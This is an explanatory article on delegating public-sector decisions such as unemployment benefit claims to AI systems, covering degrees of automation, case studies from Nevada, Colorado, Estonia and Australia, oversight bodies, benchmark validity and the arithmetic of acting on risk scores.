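# Delegating government decisions to AI: when a capable system is useful, who judges that, and how far to go

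## What does it mean to delegate a government decision to AI?

Public agencies decide who receives a pension, who gets a visa and which tax returns to inspect. They have used computers in this work for decades and now also use artificial intelligence (AI), a loose term for anything from a program that applies written rules to a system that drafts legal rulings. An agency delegates a decision to such a system when it lets the system's output wholly or largely determine what happens to a person. It can do this openly, by removing officials from the process, or gradually, without deciding to, as officials come to approve whatever the system proposes.

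Unemployment benefit claims are a good running example because agencies have tried several degrees of delegation on them. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a claim proceeds in the United States. A worker explains how and why a job ended. An official called an adjudicator then checks whether the worker earned enough in the relevant period and lost the job through no fault of their own. The employer may dispute the worker's account, for instance by alleging misconduct. If the two accounts differ, the adjudicator sends questions to one or both sides, and the exchange can take weeks. Either side may appeal. The rules are hard to master. One Californian adjudicator was still called "the new guy" after 17 years in the job, and Colorado's labour and employment code runs to nearly 400,000 words.

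### Capability, usefulness and desirability

Suppose an agency is considering an AI system for this work. The system is capable if it can do the task, which testers can check by giving it old claims and scoring the results. It is useful if it improves outcomes over the existing process once the agency has counted every cost, including the hours staff spend checking it. Usefulness is harder to establish than capability. A capable, useful system may still be undesirable, because whether the agency ought to use it also depends on the law, claimants' rights and who answers for a wrong decision.

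All three questions came up in Nevada, where the state employment agency was preparing in March 2026 to let a Google-run system draft rulings on unemployment appeals. In tests on old appeals, the system sometimes cited the wrong state law and missed documents, The Nevada Independent reported in *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. These were problems with the system's capability, and the agency's director says staff have fixed them. State senator Skip Daly doubted that the system was useful. It can draft a ruling in five minutes, but the official who heard the appeal must then spend 10 to 30 minutes checking it, while an official working alone takes between 10 minutes and several hours. On those figures, the tool would slow down the simplest appeals and speed up the hard ones, provided that half an hour is enough to check a hard one. Senator Dina Neal's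 objection would apply even if the tool saved time. The agency can use AI on claimants' appeals without their consent, and Neal thinks the state is contracting away their rights.

An AI system can do well on a test without improving the work of the people who use it. Magesh and colleagues built a tool for Colorado that drafts adjudicators' follow-up questions using a large language model, an AI system trained on text that answers questions and drafts documents. In 90 blind comparisons, the agency's own quality reviewers preferred the model's unedited questions 54 percent of the time and the questions officials had originally sent 31 percent of the time. The same blind review included questionnaires from a randomised trial, in which eight adjudicators worked with the tool in some weeks and without it in others, and chance determined who used it when. All eight called the tool useful, but it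 saved them only four seconds per questionnaire on average, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and the reviewers saw no gain in average quality.

### The steps of delegation

How much an AI system affects a claimant depends on where in the process it is used. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) ranks the possible uses of AI on an unemployment claim by their probable influence on the outcome. Six steps cover most of that range.

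At the lowest level of delegation, the system supplies information. It turns a scanned form into readable text, translates a letter, or suggests questions, as Colorado's tool does. At the next level, it selects cases for review. The US Social Security Administration uses AI to flag possible errors in disability decisions, and other agencies use risk scores to pick claims to investigate. A risk score estimates how likely a case is to have some feature, such as a payment error. Selection leaves the decision to an official, but Martin and colleagues place one version of it well up the scale: marking a claim as suspected fraud with no further investigation.

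At the next level, which includes Nevada's system, the software recommends an outcome and an official signs it or refuses to. Above that, the system decides subject to review. The software that determines eligibility for public benefits in Florida, Texas and California fits roughly at this level, because caseworkers often look over a sample of its results before they become final. Estonia goes further and lets the system decide alone. Its unemployment insurance fund has granted benefits automatically since October 2019 and refused them automatically since February 2023. Lawyers call a decision "solely automated" when no human is meaningfully involved.

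On the last step, the system runs the whole procedure. It would collect the records, write to the employer, weigh the replies, decide the claim and arrange the payment. Estonia's government chatbot, Bürokratt, is an early move in this direction. Its developers are rebuilding it to fetch data from state registers and eventually to coordinate different agencies' systems. The United Arab Emirates plans to use AI agents in government on a far larger scale.

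The lower steps, up to and including the recommendation, count as decision support, because an official considers the output and then makes the decision. How well that description fits depends on what the official actually does. Daly said of Nevada's tool, "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." If the official stops reading the drafts, the system has moved up a step or two, even though its code hasn't changed.

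### Kinds of system, kinds of decision

The steps describe a system's role but not what kind of system it is, and the word "AI" does little to clarify that. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 influential papers on AI in government. They found that in 31 percent, the system used to motivate the work was of a different kind from the one studied, and in 41 percent, the conclusions were broader than the studied system could support. Their typology has five classes, but four are enough for most purposes if we group together all statistical models trained for a single task.

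The oldest kind of system uses hand-written rules. A programmer turns the law into code, and anyone who can read the code can see why a claim failed. But a readable rule can still be harmful. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that denies benefits after six months of continuous unemployment, which looks neutral but may exclude women on maternity leave.

Statistical risk scores are based on past cases. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using a formula whose weights an auditor can inspect. More complex models often predict better on messy data such as images, but even experts cannot trace how they reach a particular result. Both kinds of model learn whatever was in the records, including the prejudices of the officials who made them.

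When an agency uses a large language model, an outside company has usually trained it for general purposes, and the agency may be tempted to trust the company's test results without running its own tests. New York City's chatbot for business owners wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. A language model will also give a fluent explanation of its answer on request, but the explanation may not match how the model produced the answer.

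An AI agent is a system, usually containing a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through other software with little supervision. When outputs are actions, checking each one afterwards is not enough, so officials must be able to watch the agent and interrupt it while it runs.

The decisions vary as much as the systems do. Some apply a fixed rule, such as requiring a person to have paid insurance for 12 of the past 36 months. Others depend on a prediction, such as whether a claimant is likely to stay unemployed for long. Still others involve discretion, meaning that an official may choose between lawful outcomes.

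Estonia's automatic decisions follow fixed rules. Applicants must be registered as unemployed, have the 12 months of insurance and, broadly, have lost their last job involuntarily. Software reads this from state registers. The *Unemployment Insurance Act* (Riigikogu, 2001) allows the fund to issue decisions "without direct intervention by a person" where the circumstances and content of the decision permit. Zolkin, Chochia and Hoffmann argue in *Automated Decision-Making in The EU Member State's Public Administration* (2023) that the practice is lawful because the statute leaves the fund no discretion. They also argue that the fund need not hear applicants first, because nothing an applicant says could change the registered data.

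Zolkin works for the fund, and the second half of the argument holds only if the registers are right. The employer enters the reason a job ended, which an adjudicator in Colorado may spend weeks questioning both sides about. The Estonian rule is mechanical partly because the state has chosen to treat one party's entry as fact, and an applicant who disagrees must challenge the decision after it arrives.

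An Australian case shows what happens when software does not match the decision the law requires. Job seekers there must complete tasks such as applying for work, and largely automated software helps to administer penalties for those who fail. Until 2022 the law required agencies to cancel a job seeker's payments when persistent failures without a reasonable excuse reached a certain point. In April 2022 parliament made cancellation discretionary, so someone had to consider the person's circumstances first. The responsible agencies did not update the software, which kept cancelling payments until July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that these cancellations, which affected 964 people, were unlawful.

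The software had no technical fault and did in 2023 what it had done in 2021, but a program built to carry out a rule was now making a discretionary decision. Calling it "AI", or refusing to, would not have helped anyone spot the problem. Other mismatches are possible too. A risk score can show that one in five claims of a certain type contains an error, but not that a particular claimant made one. A database query is a better choice than a language model for counting months of insurance because it does not invent anything.

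### Mass adjudication and the pressure to automate

Much of this activity is mass adjudication, in which agencies decide very large numbers of individual claims. American agencies decide more cases than all the federal courts combined, according to RegLab's *Mass Adjudication*. The Social Security Administration alone handles millions of disability claims a year. The *Phase One Report* (2025) of the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits calls the agency's backlog unprecedented.

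Delays harm people. As of 2017, injured veterans waited five to seven years on average for a decision on a disability appeal, and by one estimate that Magesh and colleagues cite, about 7 percent died before getting one. Hurried work also leads to mistakes. In 2022, nearly half of food stamp denials were either incorrect or lacked proper notice. Unemployment claims also arrive in waves. Before the pandemic, states paid at least 90 percent of claims on time, but in 2020 the share fell below 60 percent. A wave builds within weeks, while a new adjudicator takes years to learn the rules, so an agency that cannot add staff fast enough will look for software that can take on more claims immediately.

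Martin and colleagues conclude that heavy safeguards on every use of AI would do claimants a disservice by blocking harmless tools and leaving the backlog in place. They want scrutiny to rise with a system's autonomy. That seems right for text recognition, though regulators would need to know how much autonomy a system has in practice, which the Nevada example suggests may change over time. Speed also carries a risk, because a misinterpreted rule built into software affects every case rather than one official's caseload. Vendors who demonstrated their products during the Colorado project talked almost entirely about processing speed and hardly mentioned the quality of the decisions.

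### Who can stop a government system

When the state uses AI, its regulator is often another part of the same state, whereas a company that misuses AI faces outside regulators. The power to intervene in the state's use of AI is also spread over several bodies.

Central executive offices are the closest to the agencies. The US Office of Management and Budget, part of the President's office, sets the rules federal agencies must follow for high-impact AI. An office of this kind can forbid a use of AI before it starts or make an agency end one, but it serves the government in power, which can rewrite the rules. Some have a narrower role, such as Nevada's Governor's Technology Office, which sets statewide standards and largely stays out of individual projects. An opinion column in The Nevada Independent complained that no statute or independent oversight body protected claimants from the appeals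 tool.

Data protection authorities can ban the processing of personal data, and few government systems work without it. In August 2020, Austria's authority stopped the public employment service from using a system that scored job seekers' prospects, because it found that the service lacked a sufficient legal basis. After five years of litigation, the Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in September 2025, reasoning that advisers kept full authority to override the score. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) interprets the judgment as support for the system's continued use. However, *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*, published by The International, reports that the service had to delete the data in 2020 and that the project is over. The ban therefore ended the project permanently, even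 though the court later overturned it.

AI regulators are newer. Under the European Union's AI Act, national market surveillance authorities can order the correction or withdrawal of a system that breaches the Act. They check that the system and those who supply and use it comply with the Act, but they do not decide whether a particular claimant should have been paid. Audit offices examine how an agency performs and spends its money, as Estonia's State Audit Office does with the unemployment fund, but they normally cannot shut a system down.

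Ombudsmen investigate complaints and can open inquiries of their own. The Australian ombudsman could only make recommendations. The head of the employment department had paused the cancellations before the inquiry began, and the ombudsman advised against resuming them until policies and systems complied with the law. The department accepted every recommendation, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025). DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* reports that the department has since committed to removing automated steps where the law requires it, and that the government has set aside money for compensation. Publicity probably contributed to this response, since Australians still remembered Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme for raising welfare debts.

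Courts have the strongest powers. They can annul a decision, and in many countries they can strike down the rule behind it. But they act only when somebody brings a case, and people who have just lost their income are not well placed to sue. In Estonia, the notice of an automatic refusal tells applicants how to contest it, but the decision becomes binding once the deadline has passed.

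## Why can a system pass its tests and still not help a public office?

Before a system is in use, there are no complaints to investigate or decisions to annul, so much of the available evidence consists of test scores, often from benchmarks. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A good score is evidence of capability, but an agency that buys a system because of its score is also assuming that the system will help with the agency's own work.

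A tool that drafts questions for people claiming unemployment benefit can score well on a test and still not help the public. A high score leads to better service only if the test measures the task that adjudicators actually do, and the tool performs as well on the agency's own claims as it did on the test. Adjudicators must also work better with the tool than without it, claimants must get faster or more accurate decisions as a result, and the gain must be worth more than the tool costs. For example, the tool might write good questions that adjudicators rewrite anyway, or it might save an adjudicator half an hour on a claim that is then held up for two weeks until the employer replies.

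### What a benchmark measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. A written exam on employment law may have high construct validity as a test of legal knowledge but still be a poor test of adjudication. An adjudicator also has to notice when a claimant mentions unsafe staffing in passing, recognize that it could be a lawful reason for quitting, and ask about it.

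Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, drew on seven theories of administration, automation and the spread of technology to work out what a benchmark for AI agents would need before a public body could learn much from it. They speak of six criteria, although their review scores five:

- The tasks form a process, in which later steps depend on earlier ones, as a ruling depends on the replies to an adjudicator's questions.
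- The tasks and data are realistic, and so is the mix of tasks. Discretionary decisions take up only a small part of officials' time, so a test made up entirely of decisions leaves out most of the work.
- The tasks occur in the public sector or fall under the same legal demands.
- The benchmark reports what the system costs to run.
- It also reports whether the system treats different groups fairly.

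The researchers searched a preprint server and the proceedings of major machine-learning conferences and found just over 1,300 papers. They labelled 54 by hand, used the results to refine a language model's instructions, and had the model label the rest. No benchmark met all the criteria. Only eight were both process-based and specific to the public sector, covering subjects such as court work, climate finance and logistics. Nearly 78 percent of the benchmarks reported neither cost nor fairness, and only one reported both.

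The count of eight is rough. The language model's labels often differed from the human labels on what counted as a process, and they identified fewer public-sector benchmarks (15 percent of the papers, against 24 percent). The main finding is more reliable, because a benchmark has to report both cost and fairness to meet every criterion, and only one does. It tests how well agents use websites in several languages.

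Rystrøm and colleagues suggest treating each criterion a benchmark doesn't meet as a limit on what its score can support, not as proof that the benchmark is worthless. A test of whether a model can follow a prescribed format is still informative for an office that works with forms. This approach requires buyers who can interpret a score, and the City of Amsterdam found few. For *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people there, from data scientists to policymakers. Even technical staff struggled to connect a leaderboard score with their own projects, and interviewees said that raw scores would tempt them simply to pick the top-ranked model.

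### Faulty answer keys

Even a test of the right task misleads if it is marked wrongly. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine public benchmarks in which a system applies written rules to cases, which is close to what a benefits office does. In one set of tax problems, the scoring program deleted decimal points before reading the answer. A model that answered $259,487.13, where the key had $259,487, failed because the program read its answer as nearly $26 million. When Xiao and Cai fixed the program and rescored the same responses, each of the three models they tested went from passing 8 or 9 of the 96 cases to passing between 87 and 91. An agency relying on the original scores would have concluded that none of the models could do the work.

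In another benchmark, the answer key did not apply the tax form's instruction to enter zero when a subtraction gives a negative result. Correcting the key changed 27 of 300 answers and cut the gap between two of the models from 14 cases to 4.

Test errors that favour the system are more dangerous for an agency. In one office-work benchmark, an agent must tell managers what their equipment will cost and whether their budgets cover it. The scorer checks only the totals, so a reply with correct totals earns full marks even if it gets every budget judgement backwards. A scheduling test sets a limit of one hour between requests but accepts gaps of up to 24 hours. In a third benchmark, a reference program for a tax case counts the taxpayer's dependent father twice and leaves out the taxpayer. The mistakes cancel out, so the total is correct, but the program could give the wrong answer for a family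 of a different size.

Xiao and Cai chose benchmarks whose workings they could inspect, and they had no tax or benefits specialists to check their readings, so we cannot use their audit to estimate how common such faults are. It still shows that an agency should read some of the marked answers before relying on a score.

### Rules with nested exceptions

Eligibility rules often contain exceptions, some of which have exceptions of their own. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested language models on 225 scenarios involving such rules. Some scenarios use an invented law that requires spacecraft crew members to have 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt unless the mission is orbital, but anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt regardless of age or mission. A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence therefore qualifies.

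Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's strongest models at the time, rejected that applicant every time. In March 2026 it got 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right. The researchers ran each of the seven failed scenarios ten more times, and the model got all 70 runs wrong. Every mistake by any model in the first round was a wrongful rejection, which in a benefits office would fall on the people the exceptions exist to protect. The researchers then rewrote the instructions to make the model consider each exemption separately. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model now wrongly accepted 20 applicants.

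The authors work for Aethis, which is deploying a competing product, a rule engine. A language model turns the law into formal rules, and conventional software then applies them. The engine scored 225 out of 225, but this means little because its own rules served as the answer key. It also beat three language models on 949 cases from an outside benchmark. This is better evidence, although one model's results depended heavily on the format of the prompt. On the scenarios based on real British immigration rules, the strongest language models made no mistakes.

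The weakness also didn't last. By April, Claude Opus 4.6, still under that name and given the same prompt, got 67 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had missed two of 58 insurance scenarios in March, got all 74 right on an enlarged set. On 20 harder scenarios written to make the models fail, GPT-5.4 matched the rule engine when set to reason before answering. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so nested exceptions look like a temporary problem for the best systems.

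The improvement should worry a regulator, though. Simpson and colleagues attribute it to updates that the companies did not announce, and updates can also make a model worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 correct answers to 60 over the same month, which may be chance. An agency that tests a hosted model in March may be using a different one by April without having been told to test again.

### Uneven capability

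A model that does well on average can still be unreliable in ways that matter to a particular office, for example by guessing when it lacks the answer. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics that penalises models for guessing instead of declining to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

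By that measure, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol guessed 92 percent of the time when it reached the limit of its knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models available at the time, still guessed 51 percent of the time.

Small models can have much lower hallucination rates than more accurate ones. In the September standings on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, with 67 percent of answers correct, but a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1 percent. Samson and colleagues tested more than 30 models for use in Dutch and similarly found that models with more knowledge were not necessarily more likely to indicate when they lacked an answer. The city's advisers had asked for a separate measure of this because they could accept a model that fails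 to answer, provided it makes its limits clear. In a claims office, an adjudicator can take an unanswered question to a colleague, but a confident wrong answer may end up in a letter to the claimant.

Models are also weak at working with long documents. In a test of professional document reasoning that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September, models had to combine evidence from text, tables, footnotes and exclusions spread over thousands of pages. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, fully passed 33 percent of the tasks. Missing one point fails the whole task, which is strict, but a benefit decision that overlooks one exclusion is also wrong.

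Real case files also contain other people's mistakes, which few tests reproduce. Xiao and Cai tested the effect of such mistakes with problems adapted from a benchmark on protecting a bankrupt person's property from creditors. The benchmark gives models intermediate figures, some of them wrong. Haiku 5.5 answered 50 of 69 problems correctly with those figures, 68 with corrected figures, and all 69 with no figures. Two other models were hardly affected. A capable system may therefore do worse on an agency's records than on a clean test, and the agency will not know how much worse until it tries the system on those records.

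### The Colorado trial

Testing a system on an agency's own past cases deals with many of these problems, but the scores don't show what happens when officials start using the system. The Colorado trial by Magesh and colleagues is valuable because it covers both.

The researchers first watched adjudicators work. Many kept personal collections of questions in spreadsheets. For each claim, they searched these collections, copied questions and edited them. The tool was meant to replace this chore. One language model reads the claim and the employer's response and suggests topics to follow up, such as an accusation that the worker fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator selects topics or types an instruction, and a second model drafts the questions. The adjudicator can then edit, delete or add to them.

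For the trial, the researchers drew 200 old claims from cases that began with a worker quitting. They assigned each claim to four of the eight adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. Adjudicators handled ten claims a week, alternating between using the tool and working without it. They produced 788 drafts, and the software recorded how long each one took.

Six members of the agency's quality team and senior management then compared pairs of questionnaires for the same claim. They chose the one they would rather send, without knowing where either came from. The pairs included drafts by adjudicators with and without the tool, drafts by the model alone, and the questionnaires that Colorado had sent when it first processed the claims. The reviewers made 1,598 comparisons.

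The saving averaged four seconds but varied with the complexity of the claim. The tool sped up simple claims, but those took only a few minutes anyway. On complex claims, adjudicators saved time on drafting but spent it editing the result. Their questionnaires also grew from an average of 3.8 questions to 4.3. Adjudicators followed up on 87 percent of claims with or without the tool, so the researchers' fear that easy drafting would lead them to send unnecessary questions did not come true.

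Careless use does not explain why quality failed to improve. Adjudicators sent the model's draft unchanged only 22 percent of the time and discarded it entirely about 1 percent of the time. Their edits helped, and reviewers clearly preferred the edited drafts to the model's own. But the edited drafts were only about as good as the questionnaires the same adjudicators wrote without help.

The adjudicators' opinions were a poor indicator of this result. Six of the eight said they would use the tool regularly, but only half thought it saved them time.

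The tool may have helped some of the adjudicators. Two said it often helped them find topics they would have missed. Reviewers rated the questionnaires these two produced without the tool well below their colleagues', but the gap disappeared when the two used it. If this held more widely, it would be a gain, because a claimant's chances should not depend on which adjudicator handles the file. But the evidence comes from only two people, whom the researchers singled out by their answers to a survey taken after they had used the tool. That is enough to justify another trial with less experienced staff, but not yet enough to justify buying the tool.

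### Which baseline?

Whether Colorado's tool looks like a success depends on the baseline, meaning what the tool is compared with. These are the main comparisons that the reviewers made:

| Questionnaires compared | Number of comparisons | Reviewers' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone or the one Colorado originally sent | 90 | Model 54%, original 31% |
| Adjudicator without the tool or the one Colorado originally sent | 105 | Adjudicator 56%, original 26% |
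| Adjudicator with the tool or adjudicator without it | 750 | No clear difference |
| Adjudicator with the tool or model alone | 202 | Adjudicator with the tool |

The model is a marked improvement on the original questionnaires. An agency that made only this comparison might buy the tool, or even let it write to claimants unsupervised. But the evidence for the improvement is weaker than the percentages suggest, because a preference this strong would appear by chance about one time in ten. Adjudicators who used the tool also did not measurably differ from those who worked without it during the trial, and an agency that made that comparison would not buy it.

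Both findings can be true because adjudicators working without AI in the trial also did better than the original questionnaires. Magesh and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The agency's managers had helped choose the participants, who may have been better than average. The participants had no backlog to clear, and the trial software put all the relevant information about a claim on one screen. They may also have taken more care because they knew researchers were studying them (the Hawthorne effect).

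None of this invalidates the comparison with past work. The model gained nothing from the extra time or attention, so it may well write better questions than the office did in an ordinary week. But the comparison cannot show that the office needed a language model to improve. If the improvement came from the single screen, conventional software could do the same job, and if it came from the lack of a backlog, the agency needs more staff.

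Only the comparison between adjudicators with and without the tool was randomised, so it is the best evidence of what the tool itself contributed. But it may understate the benefit, because each adjudicator alternated between the two conditions, and anyone who learned better questions from the tool could have kept asking them in the weeks without it.

The tool should be compared with what the agency would do without it. When experienced staff have enough time, that is close to the trial's control group. In a recession, when claims surge, the alternative may be a new recruit with little training, and nobody has tested the tool against that. Magesh and colleagues expect the tool to help most in such a period, which is plausible. They also write that the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions, but their own reviewers preferred the work of unaided adjudicators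 to the model's. US federal agencies must compare high-impact AI with their existing process, so they also have to decide which version of that process to use.

Even a careful trial's main result can get lost when others describe it. Colorado's trial of an AI tool for unemployment claims found no meaningful gain in speed and did not measure how long decisions took. The tool won a national award for AI pilots in government. In *Colorado Puts AI to the Test for Unemployment Claims*, Arnold Ventures, one of the project's funders, urges governments to test tools before expanding them, but then suggests that "a tool that speeds up unemployment decisions" could help other states.

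### Outcomes and costs

Claimants care whether the decision is right and when it arrives. A better questionnaire might help with both, since one that misses a key issue can mean another round of questions or a wrong denial. But the trial used old claims and nobody sent out the new questionnaires, so it could not have shown that claimants were better off, even if reviewers had strongly preferred the assisted drafts. Magesh and colleagues leave the number of rounds, the time to a decision and the rate of appeals for future research to measure.

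If the saving of four seconds per claim were real, an office that handled 100,000 such claims a year would save about 111 hours, or less than three weeks of one adjudicator's time. If adjudicators also followed up as often as they did in the trial, claimants and employers would have to answer more than 40,000 extra questions. These might be worth answering if they prevented errors, but measuring only staff time would leave out the effort of answering them. The office would also have to pay for secure computing, maintenance, training and repeated testing.

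But even a modest improvement in accuracy could outweigh all these drawbacks, because a wrongful denial can leave someone without an income for months. An agency that measures only minutes saved could reject a tool worth having or accept one that produces mistakes faster.

### Would a stronger model change the result?

Colorado's model was small and is now old. The researchers started with a version of Meta's Llama 3 that has 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and trained it further on 46,000 examples based on the work of the state's most experienced adjudicators. Claimants' records had to stay inside the state's secure computing environment, so the researchers could not use the leading commercial models. They had to use an open-weight model, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run it on their own machines.

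This restriction still means giving up some capability. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its general index of model capability in October, mostly around private test questions, the best closed model scored 58 and the best open-weight model scored 46. Under the previous version, the gap had been 3 points. It may have widened because some open models were familiar with the public questions, or because the new tasks are harder for them. The leading open-weight model had not yet been released for download, so an agency choosing a model that week would have faced an even larger gap. However, a model on the agency's own machines changes only when the agency changes it, which avoids the unannounced updates that Simpson and colleagues suspected.

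Even with that handicap, an agency could now run a far more capable model than Colorado's, so the trial doesn't show what current systems can do. The model's drafts were worse than the adjudicators' own work, which left plenty of room for improvement. A model that picked out the important details of a complex claim would produce drafts that needed less of the editing that took up the time in the trial.

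This would help only to a limited extent. An adjudicator has to read the file to judge even a good draft, so each claim would take at least that long. Adjudicators could save more time by trusting the draft without reading the file, but then the model would in effect be deciding what claimants are asked. Quality would also be hard to raise, because adjudicators already write good questionnaires when they have the time.

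A stronger model might bring more benefit in a different role. Magesh and colleagues suggest using one while a claimant is still filling in the application, to spot missing information and ask for it immediately. That could remove some of the weeks that claims spend waiting for replies, which faster drafting cannot do. But claimants would then deal with the model directly, with no adjudicator editing its questions first, so the Colorado results would not show whether this use was safe or helpful.

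## When does a good prediction lead to a better decision?

Managers can judge a drafting tool such as Colorado's by reading its drafts. A risk score is harder to judge because it is only a number and has no effect until an official acts on it. If the office has no helpful action to take, even a perfect score is useless. A mediocre score can still be valuable if acting early does a lot of good and a false alarm does little harm.

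Child maintenance in Britain looks like a good use of a mediocre predictive model. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of the country's benefits, uses the model to pick out cases where payments may be about to break down, so that caseworkers can step in early. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* reports DWP's own estimate that this keeps 715 more cases a month out of arrears. If the model flags a case wrongly, the unnecessary offer of help probably does little harm, unlike an unnecessary fraud investigation, which can do a great deal.

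### When is a score high enough to act on?

Suppose an office is deciding whether to review a claim that has a probability *p* of being wrong. Let *b* be the benefit of reviewing a claim that is wrong and *c* the cost of reviewing one that is right, including the official's time and the claimant's trouble. On average, the review gains *p* × *b* and loses (1 − *p*) × *c*. The gain is larger than the loss when

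*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If the benefit of catching an error is nine times the harm of a false alarm, the office should review any claim with more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If the benefit and harm are equal, it should review only claims with more than a 50 percent chance of being wrong.

Suppose an office has 10,000 claims, of which 10 percent are wrong, and enough staff to review 1,000. If it picks claims at random, it will find about 100 errors. If it uses a tool and 25 percent of the claims the tool selects are wrong, it will find 250 errors, and the other 750 reviews will trouble people whose claims were correct.

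The tool finds 150 more errors than random selection and troubles 150 fewer people, so it is better whatever *b* and *c* are. But compared with no reviews at all, it gains 250*b* and loses 750*c*, so it does more good than harm only if *b* is more than three times *c*. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise a tool as two and a half times better than chance even if the office would do better to review nobody.

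The 25 percent is also an average. Suppose the tool is right about 35 percent of its 500 highest-scoring claims and 15 percent of the next 500, and that *b* is four times *c*. The threshold is then 20 percent, so only the first 500 reviews do more good than harm, even though the 1,000 together pass the test. An office that reviews as many claims as its staff can handle can easily make the mistake of reviewing the next 500 too.

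Putting *b* and *c* in the same unit is difficult, since one may be money returned to the treasury and the other a claimant's anxiety. But an oversight body can also use the rule in reverse, to infer the ratio of *b* to *c* from an office's reviews. If 25 percent of the reviews find errors, the office is acting as if *b* were at least three times *c*, and the oversight body can ask it to defend that ratio.

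### What accuracy leaves out

In 2012 Wisconsin launched a system to predict which pupils would drop out of school, partly to reduce racial disparities in achievement. It ran until 2023 and used more than 40 pieces of information about each pupil in grades 6 to 9. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), schools received no guidance on how to act on the scores, and nobody recorded what they did.

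Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated the system in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. The scores ranked pupils accurately by their risk of dropping out. The system may have raised graduation rates slightly, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect. They also argued that the state could have targeted help just as well by school and district as by scoring individual children, because the pupils at risk were concentrated in certain places. A teacher who learns that a 12-year-old is at high risk still needs to know what would help and have time to do it. In terms of the rule, Wisconsin had a good estimate of *p* but almost no information about *b*.

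A model can also predict the wrong thing. ImpactPro, a commercial tool, selected American patients for extra care. It was meant to find those with the greatest medical needs, but it predicted their healthcare costs. Predicting costs more accurately would not have solved this, because sick people who have trouble getting treatment have low costs despite their needs.

Past decisions can distort the data as well. If inspectors have mostly investigated one neighbourhood, most of the known errors will come from there, and a model trained on those records will direct inspectors to the same neighbourhood again. Records from elsewhere can also mislead. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool that American courts use to judge the risk of releasing defendants before trial, drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that adopted it, the rate of violent reoffending was less than a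 tenth of the rate in those cases. Defendants whose scores indicated high risk in the original data were much less risky there, so the tool recommended detaining too many people.

### The case against predictive optimisation

The last two examples come from *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), which defines "predictive optimisation" as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and deciding what happens to that person based on the prediction. The term excludes hand-written eligibility rules, because they involve no machine learning, and models that copy officials' past judgements, because they don't predict an event.

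They reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 applications that might fit the definition, and studied eight especially consequential ones in detail. Their objections to this kind of system are that:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The outcome a model predicts may differ from the real goal.
- Training data rarely match the population on which an agency uses the model.
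- Social outcomes are hard to predict by any method.
- Technical adjustments cannot remove unequal effects on different groups.
- A proper way to contest decisions uses up much of the time the system was supposed to save.
- People change their behaviour to suit the score.

Wang and colleagues found full or partial evidence of every flaw in all eight cases. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to show why a particular one is not harmful. At present, critics usually have to prove that a system is harmful.

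Wang and colleagues disagree with supporters of prediction mainly over how often *b* and *c* are known. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued in 2015 that many policy problems resemble deciding whether to carry an umbrella. You know what an umbrella does, and carrying one does not affect the weather, so you only need a forecast. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real problem of this kind. An agency nearly always has to learn what its action causes, and the action can change the outcome the agency predicted. For instance, a high bail amount may make a defendant more likely to reoffend.

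This argument is strong against systems like Wisconsin's but applies less directly to checking benefit claims. Strictly, checking claims falls outside the definition, because a claim is already right or wrong when the model scores it. A review does not change whether last month's payment was correct, so the task is closer than most to the umbrella problem. But an agency still has to know how a review affects the claimant, and the objections about targets, data and appeals still apply.

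The researchers chose the eight cases for their importance, so the cases are not evidence of how often these flaws occur. Whether to reject a model by default also depends on what would replace it. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is costly, inconsistent and biased, and rejecting a flawed model could leave the decision to an official who predicts worse.

### The bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that officials predict worse than a model. After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial. State law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. The researchers trained a model on several years of these cases to predict that risk from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record.

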